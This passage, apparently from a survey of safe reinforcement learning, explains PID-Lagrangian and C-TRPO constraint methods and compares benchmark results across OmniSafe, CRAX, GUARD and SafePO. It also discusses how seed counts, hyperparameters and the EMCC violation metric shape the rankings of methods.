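$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big) .$$

- $\Delta = J_c - d$ is the present excess. It is negative when the cost is below the limit.
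- $I$ is the running total of $\Delta$, which cannot fall below zero.
- $\partial$ is the recent rise in cost, or zero if the cost has fallen.

Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the ordinary rule. The next table shows the rule applied to an invented sequence of costs. The cost limit is 25, $K_I$ is 0.01, and $K_P$ and $K_D$ are each 0.02 in the columns that include them.

| Episodic cost | Ordinary rule ($I$) | With $\Delta$ | With $\Delta$ and $\partial$ |
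|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 45 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 55 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 45 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 25 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 15 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The ordinary weight is only 0.2 at the first violation and stays near its peak after the cost has fallen below the limit. The proportional term, $K_P\Delta$, makes the weight rise and fall with the cost. The derivative term, $K_D\,\partial$, adds the most when the cost starts to rise. It never lowers the weight when the cost falls, so it does not slow the agent's return to safety. In a real run, the stronger early penalty would also have kept the cost from reaching 55.

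Measured costs are noisy, so Stooke and colleagues smoothed both added terms and compared the cost with its value 15 updates earlier. They also divided the whole penalised objective by $1 + \lambda$ under both the ordinary rule and the new one. When $\lambda$ is 9, this makes the update 10% reward and 90% cost. Without the division, the update would grow tenfold and destabilise the policy.

### Fewer violations without a loss of return

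Stooke and colleagues ran experiments on four Safety Gym tasks: PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 25, CarButton1 and DoggoGoal2 with a limit of 50, and DoggoButton1 with a limit of 200. They varied $K_I$ over several orders of magnitude, with $K_P$ at 0, 0.25 or 1, and averaged four runs per setting. On DoggoGoal2, they plotted final return against summed excess cost.

On DoggoGoal2, raising $K_I$ under the ordinary rule made the oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared, but it also lowered return. In tests of the ordinary rule alone, safer training would therefore have appeared to reduce return. Adding the proportional term removed most of the oscillation over a wide range of $K_I$ while keeping returns fairly high, and it achieved combinations of high return and low violation that no setting of the ordinary rule had reached. On all four tasks, adding this term reduced violations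 for every $K_I$ below 0.1, above which the integral term dominated.

The fast ordinary rule seems to have lost return because its weight was unstable. On DoggoButton1 with $K_I = 0.1$, the weight jumped between extremes, so some updates optimized almost only reward and others almost only safety. With $K_I = 0.001$ and a proportional term, the weight stayed fairly steady, and the agent could improve its return at every update.

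*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case as a "bang-bang" response, in which the weight is the largest allowed whenever the cost is above the limit and zero whenever it is below. This is the exact best response for a fixed policy because the ordinary penalised objective is linear in the weight. Speeding up the ordinary rule moves it towards this behaviour.

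The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot on DoggoButton1. On PointGoal1, Stooke and colleagues raised the cost limit from 10 to 35 after 5 million steps, and the derivative term made the cost rise more gradually to its new level, which could give a human supervisor time to step in.

These results appear as curves, so they support "no visible loss" better than any exact percentage. The proportional version also had more chances to produce a good run because it used two values of $K_P$, although a lucky setting would not explain an improvement across so many values of $K_I$. A limit of 200 allows the robot to be unsafe for a fifth of each episode, so the result on DoggoButton1 may not carry over to strict limits.

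The right settings also depend on the size of the rewards. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the best policy stays the same, but the weight on cost must be 10 times as large to have the same effect. Fixed settings can therefore be far too strict on a task with small rewards. To correct for this, Stooke and colleagues rescaled the cost part of each update to match the size of the reward part. On PointGoal1, learning was nearly the same with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10.

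*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* uses a later rule that tolerates some excess cost at first. The rule adjusts the weight to steer the cost towards a target that starts at the agent's current cost and falls smoothly to the limit. It also corrects for the estimated effect of other policy changes on the cost. With PPO on RacecarGoal, the average episodic cost over training was 21.2 with the moving target and 36.4 when the limit applied from the start.

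The same study reports numerical final returns only for the Swimmer velocity task. The new rule's return was 2% lower than the PID rule's with PPO and 26% higher with TRPO, and its final cost was lower in both cases. The study does not report Swimmer's costs during training, so these figures indicate only that the new rule does not necessarily harm the final policy.

### C-TRPO shrinks updates that approach the limit

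CPO's constraint has no effect on an update until the policy is close to the limit. C-TRPO, from Milosevic and colleagues, makes the limit felt earlier by changing how the algorithm measures the distance between two policies. To TRPO's distance, which may not exceed $\delta$, it adds a term based on how much of the remaining cost allowance the new policy would use:

$$D_{\text{KL}} + \beta\left[A - (m - A)\,\ln\frac{m}{m - A}\right] \le \delta .$$

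Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is TRPO's usual distance, $m$ is the gap between the current cost and the limit, and $A$ is the predicted rise in cost. A policy with a predicted cost above the limit counts as infinitely far away.

If $\delta = 0.01$ and $\beta = 1$, and we ignore the usual distance, the largest predicted rise in cost that the rule permits is about 0.44 when the gap to the cost limit is 10, 0.14 when it is 1, and 0.04 when it is 0.1. The policy therefore slows down as it approaches the limit and tends to move along the boundary instead of towards it. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the method becomes CPO.

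Milosevic and colleagues proved that an idealised version of C-TRPO, with infinitely small, exact updates, stays within the set of safe policies if it starts there and converges to the best safe return. The proof assumes a finite number of states and a policy flexible enough to represent any behaviour. The practical version has to estimate costs from samples, and a randomly initialised policy may be unsafe from the start. When the cost exceeds the limit, C-TRPO takes recovery steps, as CPO does, but continues them until the cost falls to 80% of the limit, which keeps the cost from hovering around the limit.

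An ablation tested the two changes separately. Adding the 80% rule to CPO made it safer, but C-TRPO had lower violations even without that rule. The rule slightly reduced C-TRPO's return.

### Matched pairs on eight tasks

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using five seeds, 10 million steps and a cost limit of 25. They also reported cost regret, their sum of excess cost, so we can compare pairs of methods that share an underlying algorithm. Each cell below gives final return, final cost and cost regret as interquartile means, which exclude the most extreme runs.

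| Task | PPO-Lag | CPPO-PID | CPO | C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Velocity | 3,211 / 29 / 1,768 | 3,205 / 26 / 1,417 | 3,107 / 25 / 1,324 | 3,099 / 19 / 244 |
| HalfCheetah Velocity | 3,034 / 23 / 3,340 | 3,036 / 27 / 2,094 | 2,824 / 23 / 1,142 | 2,834 / 20 / 105 |
| Humanoid Velocity | 5,815 / 13 / 1,299 | 5,877 / 20 / 914 | 5,570 / 16 / 117 | 5,513 / 12 / 186 |
| Hopper Velocity | 240 / 39 / 5,910 | 1,658 / 19 / 3,650 | 1,696 / 26 / 3,568 | 1,669 / 20 / 1,056 |
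| Racecar Circle | 30.9 / 32 / 6,322 | 8.1 / 33 / 2,574 | 29.8 / 23 / 2,247 | 30.3 / 22 / 1,466 |
| Point Goal | 9.4 / 23 / 5,136 | 6.1 / 22 / 2,234 | 20.4 / 28 / 2,532 | 20.9 / 30 / 2,460 |
| Point Push | 0.6 / 18 / 3,465 | 1.0 / 23 / 1,981 | 0.7 / 29 / 2,701 | 0.9 / 27 / 2,626 |
| Car Button | 0.3 / 39 / 22,554 | −1.2 / 24 / 3,256 | 1.1 / 34 / 6,067 | 1.0 / 37 / 6,300 |

If each update used 20,000 steps, as in SafePO, a cost regret of 2,500 would mean an average excess of 5 per episode, or a cumulative violation of 0.2.

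Safer training loses almost no return on the velocity tasks. CPPO-PID has 20% to 37% less cost regret than PPO-Lag on Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, and their returns differ by about 1% at most. PPO-Lag failed to learn on Hopper, so the two methods can't be compared there to measure lost return. C-TRPO has 70% to 91% less cost regret than CPO on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with returns within 2%. On Humanoid, C-TRPO has more cost regret than CPO, but both values are small.

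P3O came closest to violation-free training, with a cost regret of 0 on Humanoid, 11 on Ant, 14 on Hopper and 228 on HalfCheetah. Its returns were 0.4% to 6% lower than those of CPPO-PID on Hopper and PPO-Lag on the other three tasks. A loss of 0% to 6% is therefore a fair range for velocity tasks. The speed limit itself lowers returns to about half of PPO's on most of these tasks.

The pairs differ much more on the Circle and Goal tasks. On Racecar Circle, C-TRPO has 35% less cost regret than CPO and the same return. Compared with TRPO-Lag, which had a return of 34.6 and a cost of 21, C-TRPO has 70% less cost regret and a 12% lower return, though the confidence intervals for return overlap slightly. CPPO-PID has 59% less cost regret than PPO-Lag on the same task, but its return is 74% lower, and the confidence intervals for return do not overlap.

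C-TRPO has even less cost regret than CPPO-PID on Racecar Circle and achieves almost four times the return, so safer training does not require the 74% loss. The loss more likely came from a penalty that was too strong for the task, since CPPO-PID loses no return on the velocity tasks, where rewards are much larger.

On Point Goal, CPPO-PID's return is 35% below PPO-Lag's, but the confidence intervals overlap. C-TRPO's return is more than three times CPPO-PID's, with similar cost regret. C-TRPO's final cost of 30 exceeds the limit, so part of that return does not count. But if standing still yields no return and incurs no cost, an agent that followed C-TRPO's policy in three quarters of its episodes and stood still in the rest would have a cost of about 22 and a return of about 16, still more than twice CPPO-PID's.

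The same calculation applies to P3O, which earned only 0.9 on Racecar Circle at a final cost of 13. Milosevic and colleagues attribute its low returns to the wide margin it leaves below the cost limit. That margin can explain only part of the loss, because following C-TRPO's policy in 60% of episodes would give the same cost and a return of about 18. P3O must have lost the rest by learning poorly.

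Taken at face value, the loss of return on Circle and Goal tasks ranges from nothing to 74%. Judging by the best methods, the loss on Racecar Circle seems to be about 12% or less. On Point Goal, C-TRPO has 40% less cost regret than TRPO-Lag and no lower return, but both end slightly above the cost limit.

The Button and Push tasks cannot show how much return safer training loses until some method learns them safely. No safe method earned a return above 2.7 on Point Push or 2.3 on Car Button. CPPO-PID's cost regret on Car Button is 86% below PPO-Lag's, but neither method had learned to press buttons, so there was no return for safer training to reduce.

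### When early caution does lower return

Reducing violations does not seem to lower return when the reduction comes from smoother control of the cost. An agent whose cost swings above and below the limit does not learn more from its high-cost phases than one that stays near the limit. Velocity tasks make it especially easy to reduce violations without losing return, because training starts within the speed limit. In paired runs by Mani and colleagues, SHAPO lowered TRPO-Sauté's cost rate on PointGoal1 without reducing return, which suggests that navigation tasks also leave some room for such improvement.

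On Ant, Milosevic and colleagues could raise $\beta$ to 1 without reducing return. Higher values lowered it, partly because the added distance term is noisier than TRPO's own.

Wagner and colleagues describe a small task in which caution permanently lowers the agent's return. The agent first chooses whether to enter a second state, where the reward is. There, it can take a safe action or one that may incur a cost. Under the best policy, the agent always enters and then takes the safe action. The cost limit is zero, and the agent starts by choosing actions at random.

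CPO's recovery step reduces cost as quickly as possible, and entering less often reduces it right away. While the agent still sometimes takes the unsafe action, entering more often would raise the cost, so no later update makes that change. The return can therefore never exceed $\gamma p$, where $p$ is the initial probability of entering and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The best safe policy earns $\gamma$, so an agent that enters half the time at first can earn at most half of the best safe return.

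A robot among hazards may also respond to a strong early penalty by learning to avoid the area around the reward instead of learning to move safely there. With a cost limit of 25, this behavior need not be permanent, because an agent with zero cost can have a few accidents when it tries again and still stay within the limit. But if the weight on cost falls slowly, much of the training may be over by the time it is low enough for the agent to try again.

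## How far the rankings of methods agree

OmniSafe and CRAX rank some of the same methods very differently. P3O gets almost no return on OmniSafe's PointGoal1 but wins more task levels than any other method in CRAX. FOCOPS learns to run on OmniSafe's Humanoid task but barely learns on CRAX's. The table gives the final return and final cost of the five safe methods that both suites tested, with PPO for reference.

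| Method | Point Goal, OmniSafe | Point Goal, CRAX | Humanoid Velocity, OmniSafe | Humanoid Velocity, CRAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 25.4 / 55.7 | 36.6 / 100.4 | 9,116 / 960 | 5,376 / 1,153 |
| PPO-Lag | 13.0 / 25.8 | 34.3 / 24.9 | 6,624 / 5.9 | 2,443 / 12.0 |
| PPO-PID | 8.4 / 25.7 | 34.0 / 24.9 | 6,579 / 3.8 | 2,416 / 14.3 |
| P3O | 1.6 / 31.1 | 33.6 / 25.2 | 6,342 / 126.4 | 1,626 / 19.3 |
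| FOCOPS | 15.0 / 33.7 | 37.2 / 25.1 | 6,489 / 13.9 | 228 / 3.1 |
| PPO-Sauté | 7.1 / 20.0 | 33.9 / 94.0 | 6,401 / 17.1 | 2,867 / 480.5 |

On Point Goal, the methods rank in the same order by return in OmniSafe and CRAX, with FOCOPS first and P3O last. This agreement means little because the gaps between methods are so different. P3O's return is 6% of PPO's in OmniSafe and 92% in CRAX, where the four methods behind FOCOPS are within about 2% of one another.

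P3O's eight wins in CRAX are also mostly on other kinds of tasks. Seven are on walking robots, and six of those are on tasks that OmniSafe lacks (Spider Lift, Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway).

The disagreement about FOCOPS is harder to dismiss. Its return on Humanoid Velocity is 98% of PPO-Lag's in OmniSafe but 9% in CRAX. PPO-Sauté also does worse in CRAX, where it meets the cost limit on only six of 24 task levels, compared with 12 of 14 tasks in OmniSafe, including all six velocity tasks.

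### Tasks, training length and settings

CRAX's Point robot is easier to steer than Safety-Gymnasium's because it is a sphere that can move in any direction, whereas Safety-Gymnasium's has to turn before it can move in a new direction. CRAX also grades the cost of its hazard zones, so a robot that brushes the edge of one incurs little cost. Both differences make it easier to collect goals within the cost limit, although CRAX's denser hazards make it harder.

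CRAX trains for 50 times as many steps as OmniSafe, which gives methods that learn slowly time to catch up. This may be why P3O and PPO-Lag earn similar returns on Point Goal in CRAX but not in OmniSafe. Extra time to catch up can't explain why FOCOPS did worse on Humanoid Velocity in CRAX than in OmniSafe.

Sauté's results depend on the discount it applies to its cost budget. Tomilin and colleagues varied this discount on Point Goal, Point Push and Reacher Reach. With a discount of 0.95, final costs were between 84 and 102. With 0.999, they were between 0.2 and 11.4, but returns were negative on the two Point tasks. A likely reason is that the discount determines how much late accidents count. With CRAX's default of 0.99, a cost incurred 500 steps into an episode has less than 1% of the weight of the same cost at the start, compared with 61% at 0.999.

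No tested Sauté setting gave both a safe policy and a good return on either Point task. CRAX's main results therefore show a version of Sauté that earns reward but violates the limit, while OmniSafe's navigation results are closer to the version that is safe but earns little reward.

P3O's penalty factor may explain part of its improvement. Raising the factor's starting value from 0.001 to 0.1 lowered P3O's return on Point Push from 57.1 to 34.0, so a strong initial penalty can reduce return. But the same change made no difference on Point Goal, the task where the two suites differ most on P3O, and it raised the return slightly on Reacher Reach.

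Tomilin and colleagues did not vary FOCOPS's settings on any walking task, so the cause of its failure there remains unknown.

### GUARD: seven safe methods built on TRPO

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) provides another ranking and reports the cost rate of every method. Its nine robots are Point, a swimmer, a one-legged hopper, three walking robots, two robot arms and a drone. They reach goals, push a ball, chase moving targets or keep intruders out of a protected area, while avoiding eight hazard zones. On the goal task, the hazards can also be "ghosts" that drift towards the robot.

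All methods use TRPO and networks of the same size, so they differ mainly in how they handle cost. Besides TRPO-Lag, CPO and PCPO, the comparison includes four methods that the larger suites leave out:

- FAC is a Lagrangian method in which a neural network sets a separate weight on cost for each state.
- IPO adds a penalty that rises steeply as the cost approaches the limit.
- Safety Layer changes each action to the nearest one that a linear model predicts to be safe.
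- USL also corrects actions, in small steps guided by a learned estimate of future cost.

Zhao and colleagues set the cost limit to zero and ran two seeds per task. They trained most robots for 6 million steps, and Ant and Walker for 30 million. They divided each result by TRPO's and capped normalised return at 1:

$$\text{normalised return} = \min\!\left(\frac{J_r}{J_r^{\text{TRPO}}},\; 1\right) .$$

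The cap prevents inflated scores like RCPO's 5.30 in SafePO. For example, when the six-jointed arm has to avoid ghosts, CPO's return is almost ten times TRPO's, but CPO's score is capped at 1.

The next table averages these scores over the nine robots on the goal task with fixed hazards.

| Method | Return | Final cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lag | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| FAC | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
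| IPO | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| PCPO | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| CPO | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| USL | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Safety Layer | 0.55 | 1.27 | 1.12 |

The methods rank in the same order by final cost and by cost rate, so on these tasks, judging only the finished policies would have led to the same choice of method as measuring harm during training. The order by cost rate also stays the same when ghosts replace the fixed hazards. On the ball-pushing task, only CPO and PCPO swap ranks, excluding the drone, whose cost rates are too close to zero to compare.

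The ranking of methods by cost rate therefore stays largely the same across tasks that share code and settings. This suggests that differences in code and settings cause much of the disagreement between OmniSafe and CRAX.

Results for individual robots vary more. Safety Layer has the highest average cost mainly because of Ant, where its final cost is 46.0, compared with 8.0 for TRPO. Without Ant, its average final cost would be 0.71, close to IPO's. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure on Ant to the linear model, which is a poor fit for a robot with complicated movements.

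On the three-jointed arm, Safety Layer has a lower final cost than TRPO-Lag (0.48 against 2.14) but twice the cost rate (0.0115 against 0.0057), so their ranking depends on the measure. Safety Layer and USL ignore cost for the first third of training while they collect data for their cost models. Even if either method then became perfectly safe, its cost rate would still be about a third of TRPO's.

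### What a limit of zero does to GUARD's ranking

In GUARD, no safe method reached zero cost on any of the nine goal tasks with fixed hazards. But TRPO, which ignores cost, had final costs of only 1.7 to 23.9 on these tasks, already below the usual limit of 25. GUARD's ranking therefore reflects how far methods reduce a cost that is already low, whereas OmniSafe and CRAX mostly test whether a method can bring a high cost under the limit.

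This difference may explain why TRPO-Lag still does fairly well in GUARD. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) reports that Lagrangian methods could not earn a reasonable return on Safety Gym tasks with a cost limit of zero. On the goal task with the Point robot, TRPO has a final cost of 7.5 in GUARD and 45.9 in OmniSafe, with nearly the same return in both. With fewer accidents, the weight on cost rises more slowly, so the agent has more time to learn the task.

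The zero limit may also have handicapped IPO, which has the lowest return. Its penalty depends on the logarithm of the unused allowance,

$$\frac{1}{t}\,\log\,(d - J_c),$$

where $t$ sets how sharply the penalty rises. When $d$ is zero and the agent incurs any cost, this is the logarithm of a negative number, which is undefined. The program has to use some substitute, and IPO's low return may come from the substitute and not from the method itself.

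### Orderings that recur

CPO ends with a higher cost than TRPO-Lag on navigation tasks in four comparisons. Ray and colleagues found this in Safety Gym in 2019, and SafePO's averages show a small difference in the same direction. CPO's final cost is also higher on seven of the eight navigation tasks in OmniSafe, and for seven of the nine robots on GUARD's goal task with fixed hazards. Safety Gym and GUARD, the only two comparisons that report a cost rate, both give CPO the higher one. On velocity tasks the order often reverses, and CPO has the lower final cost on four of the six in OmniSafe.

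PPO-Lag is usually among the more reliable methods at meeting the cost limit. It exceeds the limit on the fewest navigation tasks in SafePO and on only one task level in CRAX. It does less well in OmniSafe, where it meets the limit on three of the eight navigation tasks, more than FOCOPS, CUP, P3O and CPO but fewer than the Sauté and Simmer methods.

The ranking by return is much less stable. On average, CPO's return is more than twice TRPO-Lag's in Safety Gym and about 50% higher in GUARD, but slightly lower in SafePO, excluding the unusable Point Push scores.

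### Too few seeds

Tomilin and colleagues trained every method in CRAX with 20 seeds on all eight level 1 tasks and measured how precise the average becomes as seeds are added. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval was about 90% of the average with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With three seeds, a method that averages a return of 50 would have an interval from about 30 to 70.

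A standard confidence interval has a half-width of

$$t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $t_{n-1}$ is a factor that allows for the uncertainty in $s$. This makes the half-width 9.0 times $s$ with two seeds, 2.5 times with three, 1.2 times with five and 0.7 times with ten. Much of the early improvement comes from a better estimate of how much the runs vary.

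Ray and colleagues used three seeds, and Zhao and colleagues used two. Averaging over many tasks partly cancels chance errors. If errors on GUARD's nine robots are independent, the average has a third of the error of a single result. Even so, the difference in cost rate between TRPO-Lag (0.61) and FAC (0.64) is too small to rank one above the other.

Three seeds can also make a result look more certain than it is. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree. Tomilin and colleagues found that agents occasionally fail to learn a useful policy on the hardest tasks. If one run in five fails, three seeds will show no failures about half the time, and ten seeds will show none about 11% of the time.

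In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues ran their default settings on Reacher Reach twice for 500 million steps, with ten seeds for the main comparison and three for the study of settings. Comparing the two gives an unplanned test of how well the results repeat.

| Method | Return, ten seeds | Return, three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Sauté | 176.6 | 24.8 |
| FOCOPS | 149.4 | 120.7 |
| PPO-Lag | 100.2 | 56.8 |
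| P3O | 98.6 | 31.4 |
| PPO-PID | 89.4 | 67.9 |

PPO-Sauté falls from first place to last on the only task it wins in CRAX. All five returns are lower with three seeds. By chance alone, all five would move in the same direction only about once in 16 times, so something else may have differed between the two sets of runs.

*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) also warns that reruns of its FormulaOne racing task with identical settings can diverge substantially.

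### Settings that have nothing to do with safety

A setting called $\epsilon$ controls how tightly PPO clips its objective. If $r$ is an action's new probability divided by its old one and $A$ is the action's advantage, PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(r A,\; \text{clip}(r,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big) .$$

With $\epsilon = 0.3$, the objective stops increasing once a good action becomes 30% more likely. Lowering $\epsilon$ to 0.1 reduces that limit to 10%, so the policy changes in smaller steps. PPO-Lag, PPO-PID and P3O all clip the objective this way, but FOCOPS does not.

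Tomilin and colleagues changed this and other general settings one at a time, with three seeds and 300 million steps. The table shows returns on Point Push at level 1. The entropy bonus rewards the agent for varying its actions.

| Setting | PPO-Lag | PPO-PID | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (clip 0.3, entropy bonus 0.005) | 25.3 | 31.4 | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| Clip 0.1 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 82.1 | – |
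| Entropy bonus 0.02 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 74.5 | 29.3 |
| No entropy bonus | 4.7 | 4.0 | 9.8 | 53.5 |
| Learning rate doubled | 51.4 | 58.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 |

FOCOPS's return is twice PPO-Lag's with the default settings, 11 times PPO-Lag's without an entropy bonus, and less than half of PPO-Lag's with a larger bonus. The same change in settings can help one method and harm another, so giving every method the same settings can still favor one of them.

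The clip also explains most of FOCOPS's lead on the other two tasks in the study. On Reacher Reach, lowering the clip to 0.1 raised PPO-Lag's return from 38.0 to 108.7, close to FOCOPS's 112.9. On Point Goal, it raised PPO-Lag's return from 33.9 to 37.2, slightly above FOCOPS's 36.8. Tuning could improve FOCOPS too. On Point Push, the best safe result Tomilin and colleagues found for it was 71.2, using a weaker penalty for moving away from the old policy, compared with 81.2 for PPO-Lag.

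Such settings also affect estimates of how much return an agent loses by being safe. Unconstrained PPO earned 64.5 on Point Push with a clip of 0.3. Relative to that score, PPO-Lag with a clip of 0.1 would have a normalised return of 1.26, which would wrongly suggest that obeying the limit made the task easier.

Final cost is much less sensitive to configuration than final return. On Point Goal and Point Push, the costs of PPO-Lag, PPO-PID and FOCOPS stayed within about 1.5 of the limit in all but one configuration. Conclusions about which of these methods can meet a limit are therefore more reliable than conclusions about which achieves the highest return while doing so.

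Research on reinforcement learning in general also gives reasons to doubt rankings of methods. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) argues that any proposed ranking is questionable because methods are sensitive to their settings, and notes that the order can also change with the length of training. SafePO's checks showed that different implementations of the same algorithm can produce different results. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025), using a different implementation changed two of three findings from an earlier study.

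### The weight on cost

The same weight can be stricter than necessary on one task and much too lenient on another. In CRAX, PPO-Cost's fixed weight of 1 gives a final cost of 1.0 on Humanoid Velocity and 150.8 on Point Push at level 1.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested its trained models with eight fixed penalty weights between 0.3 and 1,000 to find the largest weight up to which return stayed above 75% of its value without a penalty. That weight was 1 in DarkRoom (a simple navigation task), 10 on CarGoal and HalfCheetah, and 30 on PointGoal and Ant. A benchmark that used a weight of 10 on every task would therefore make the method look poor in DarkRoom because of the choice of weight.

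Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise found that results across eight tasks were highly sensitive to the weight. Within a single task, the cost limit also affects how restrictive the constraint is, so a weight tuned for one limit may not suit another.

Methods that adjust the weight during training should depend less on its starting value, and CRAX partly supports this. When PPO-Lag adjusted its weight ten times as fast, return barely changed on Point Goal (34.5 to 34.1), but it fell by 26% on Point Push and by 29% on Reacher Reach, where cost also rose above the limit. These effects are much smaller than those of the clip.

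This robustness may not carry over to tasks with several constraints. *LOCU* (2026) tested a PID-Lagrangian method on such a task, with coefficients similar to those Stooke and colleagues used. Only $K_I$ values in a narrow range around 0.001 kept the costs fairly steady near their limits. Each constraint has its own weight, and all the weights act on the same policy, so correcting one cost can disturb another.

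### Counting the longest run of unsafe steps

Even with identical training runs, the ranking can depend on how researchers score harm. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker argue in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that one long violation is worse than several short ones with the same total cost. A cleaning robot also learns more about where the edge of a forbidden area is by crossing it now and then than by staying inside the area.

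Their measure is the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each episode $\tau$, let $m_\tau$ be the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps and $l_\tau$ the length of the episode. Each batch of episodes $D$ gets the score of its worst episode, and EMCC averages these scores over training:

$$\text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\max_{\tau \in D}\; \frac{m_\tau}{l_\tau}\Big] .$$

A 1,000-step episode scores 0.025 if the agent is unsafe on 25 steps in a row, but 0.001 if those 25 steps are all separate. The cost rate is 0.025 in both cases. In their experiments, Eckel and colleagues divided training into thirds and averaged only the worst 10% of batches in each.

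One study compared five methods with three seeds on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks. TRPO-Lag and CPO are on-policy, and the other three build on the off-policy algorithm SAC. SAC-Lag adds an adjustable weight on cost, SAC-LB uses a smooth barrier penalty instead, and WCSAC limits the average cost of the worst half of outcomes. The table shows the results on PointCircle1.

| Method | Cost rate | EMCC, first third | EMCC, middle third | EMCC, last third | Final cost |
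|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lag | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 74.7 |
| CPO | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 13.2 |
| SAC-Lag | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 182.4 |
| SAC-LB | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 119.5 |
| WCSAC | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 92.7 |

The methods rank differently by cost rate and by EMCC. SAC-Lag has almost twice TRPO-Lag's cost rate, but its EMCC is lower throughout training. In the last two thirds of training, SAC-Lag has the lowest EMCC of all five methods, although it has the highest cost rate and its final cost is more than seven times the limit of 25.

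Part of this reversal arises because EMCC scores each batch by its worst episode. On this task the on-policy methods collected 20 episodes per batch and the SAC methods one, and the worst of 20 episodes is usually worse than a single episode. Suppose that an agent scores 0.5 in 1% of episodes and 0.05 in the rest. With one episode per batch, the worst 10% of batches average 0.095. With 20 episodes per batch, about 18% of batches contain a bad episode, so the worst 10% average 0.5 even though the agent's behaviour is the same.

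Comparisons between methods with the same batch size avoid this problem. TRPO-Lag has both a higher cost rate and a higher EMCC than CPO on all three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, so their order is the same on either measure. The order of SAC-Lag and WCSAC does depend on the measure on PointCircle1, where WCSAC has a lower cost rate (0.18 against 0.33) but its longest violations last longer than SAC-Lag's in every third of training.

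CPO also had a lower cost rate than TRPO-Lag on all three tasks, the reverse of their usual order in Safety Gym and GUARD. But neither method had a positive return on PointGoal1, so this result is weak evidence of how they compare once agents have learned the task.

Eckel and colleagues also built Circle2D, a small task with 50-step episodes in which the agent tries to get close to the centre of a forbidden circle. At the hardest level, CPO and WCSAC both have a cost rate of 0.11, but in the last third of training CPO has an EMCC of 0.20 and WCSAC 0.50. CPO collected ten episodes per batch and WCSAC one, so the true difference is probably larger.

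EMCC can also favour an unsafe agent if it is quick. On level 1 of Circle2D, TRPO-Lag learned to go straight through the forbidden circle, and its final cost was almost twice the limit of 5. It still had the lowest EMCC of the five methods in the last two thirds of training, because each crossing was short. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the curve of episodic cost, which stayed above the limit.
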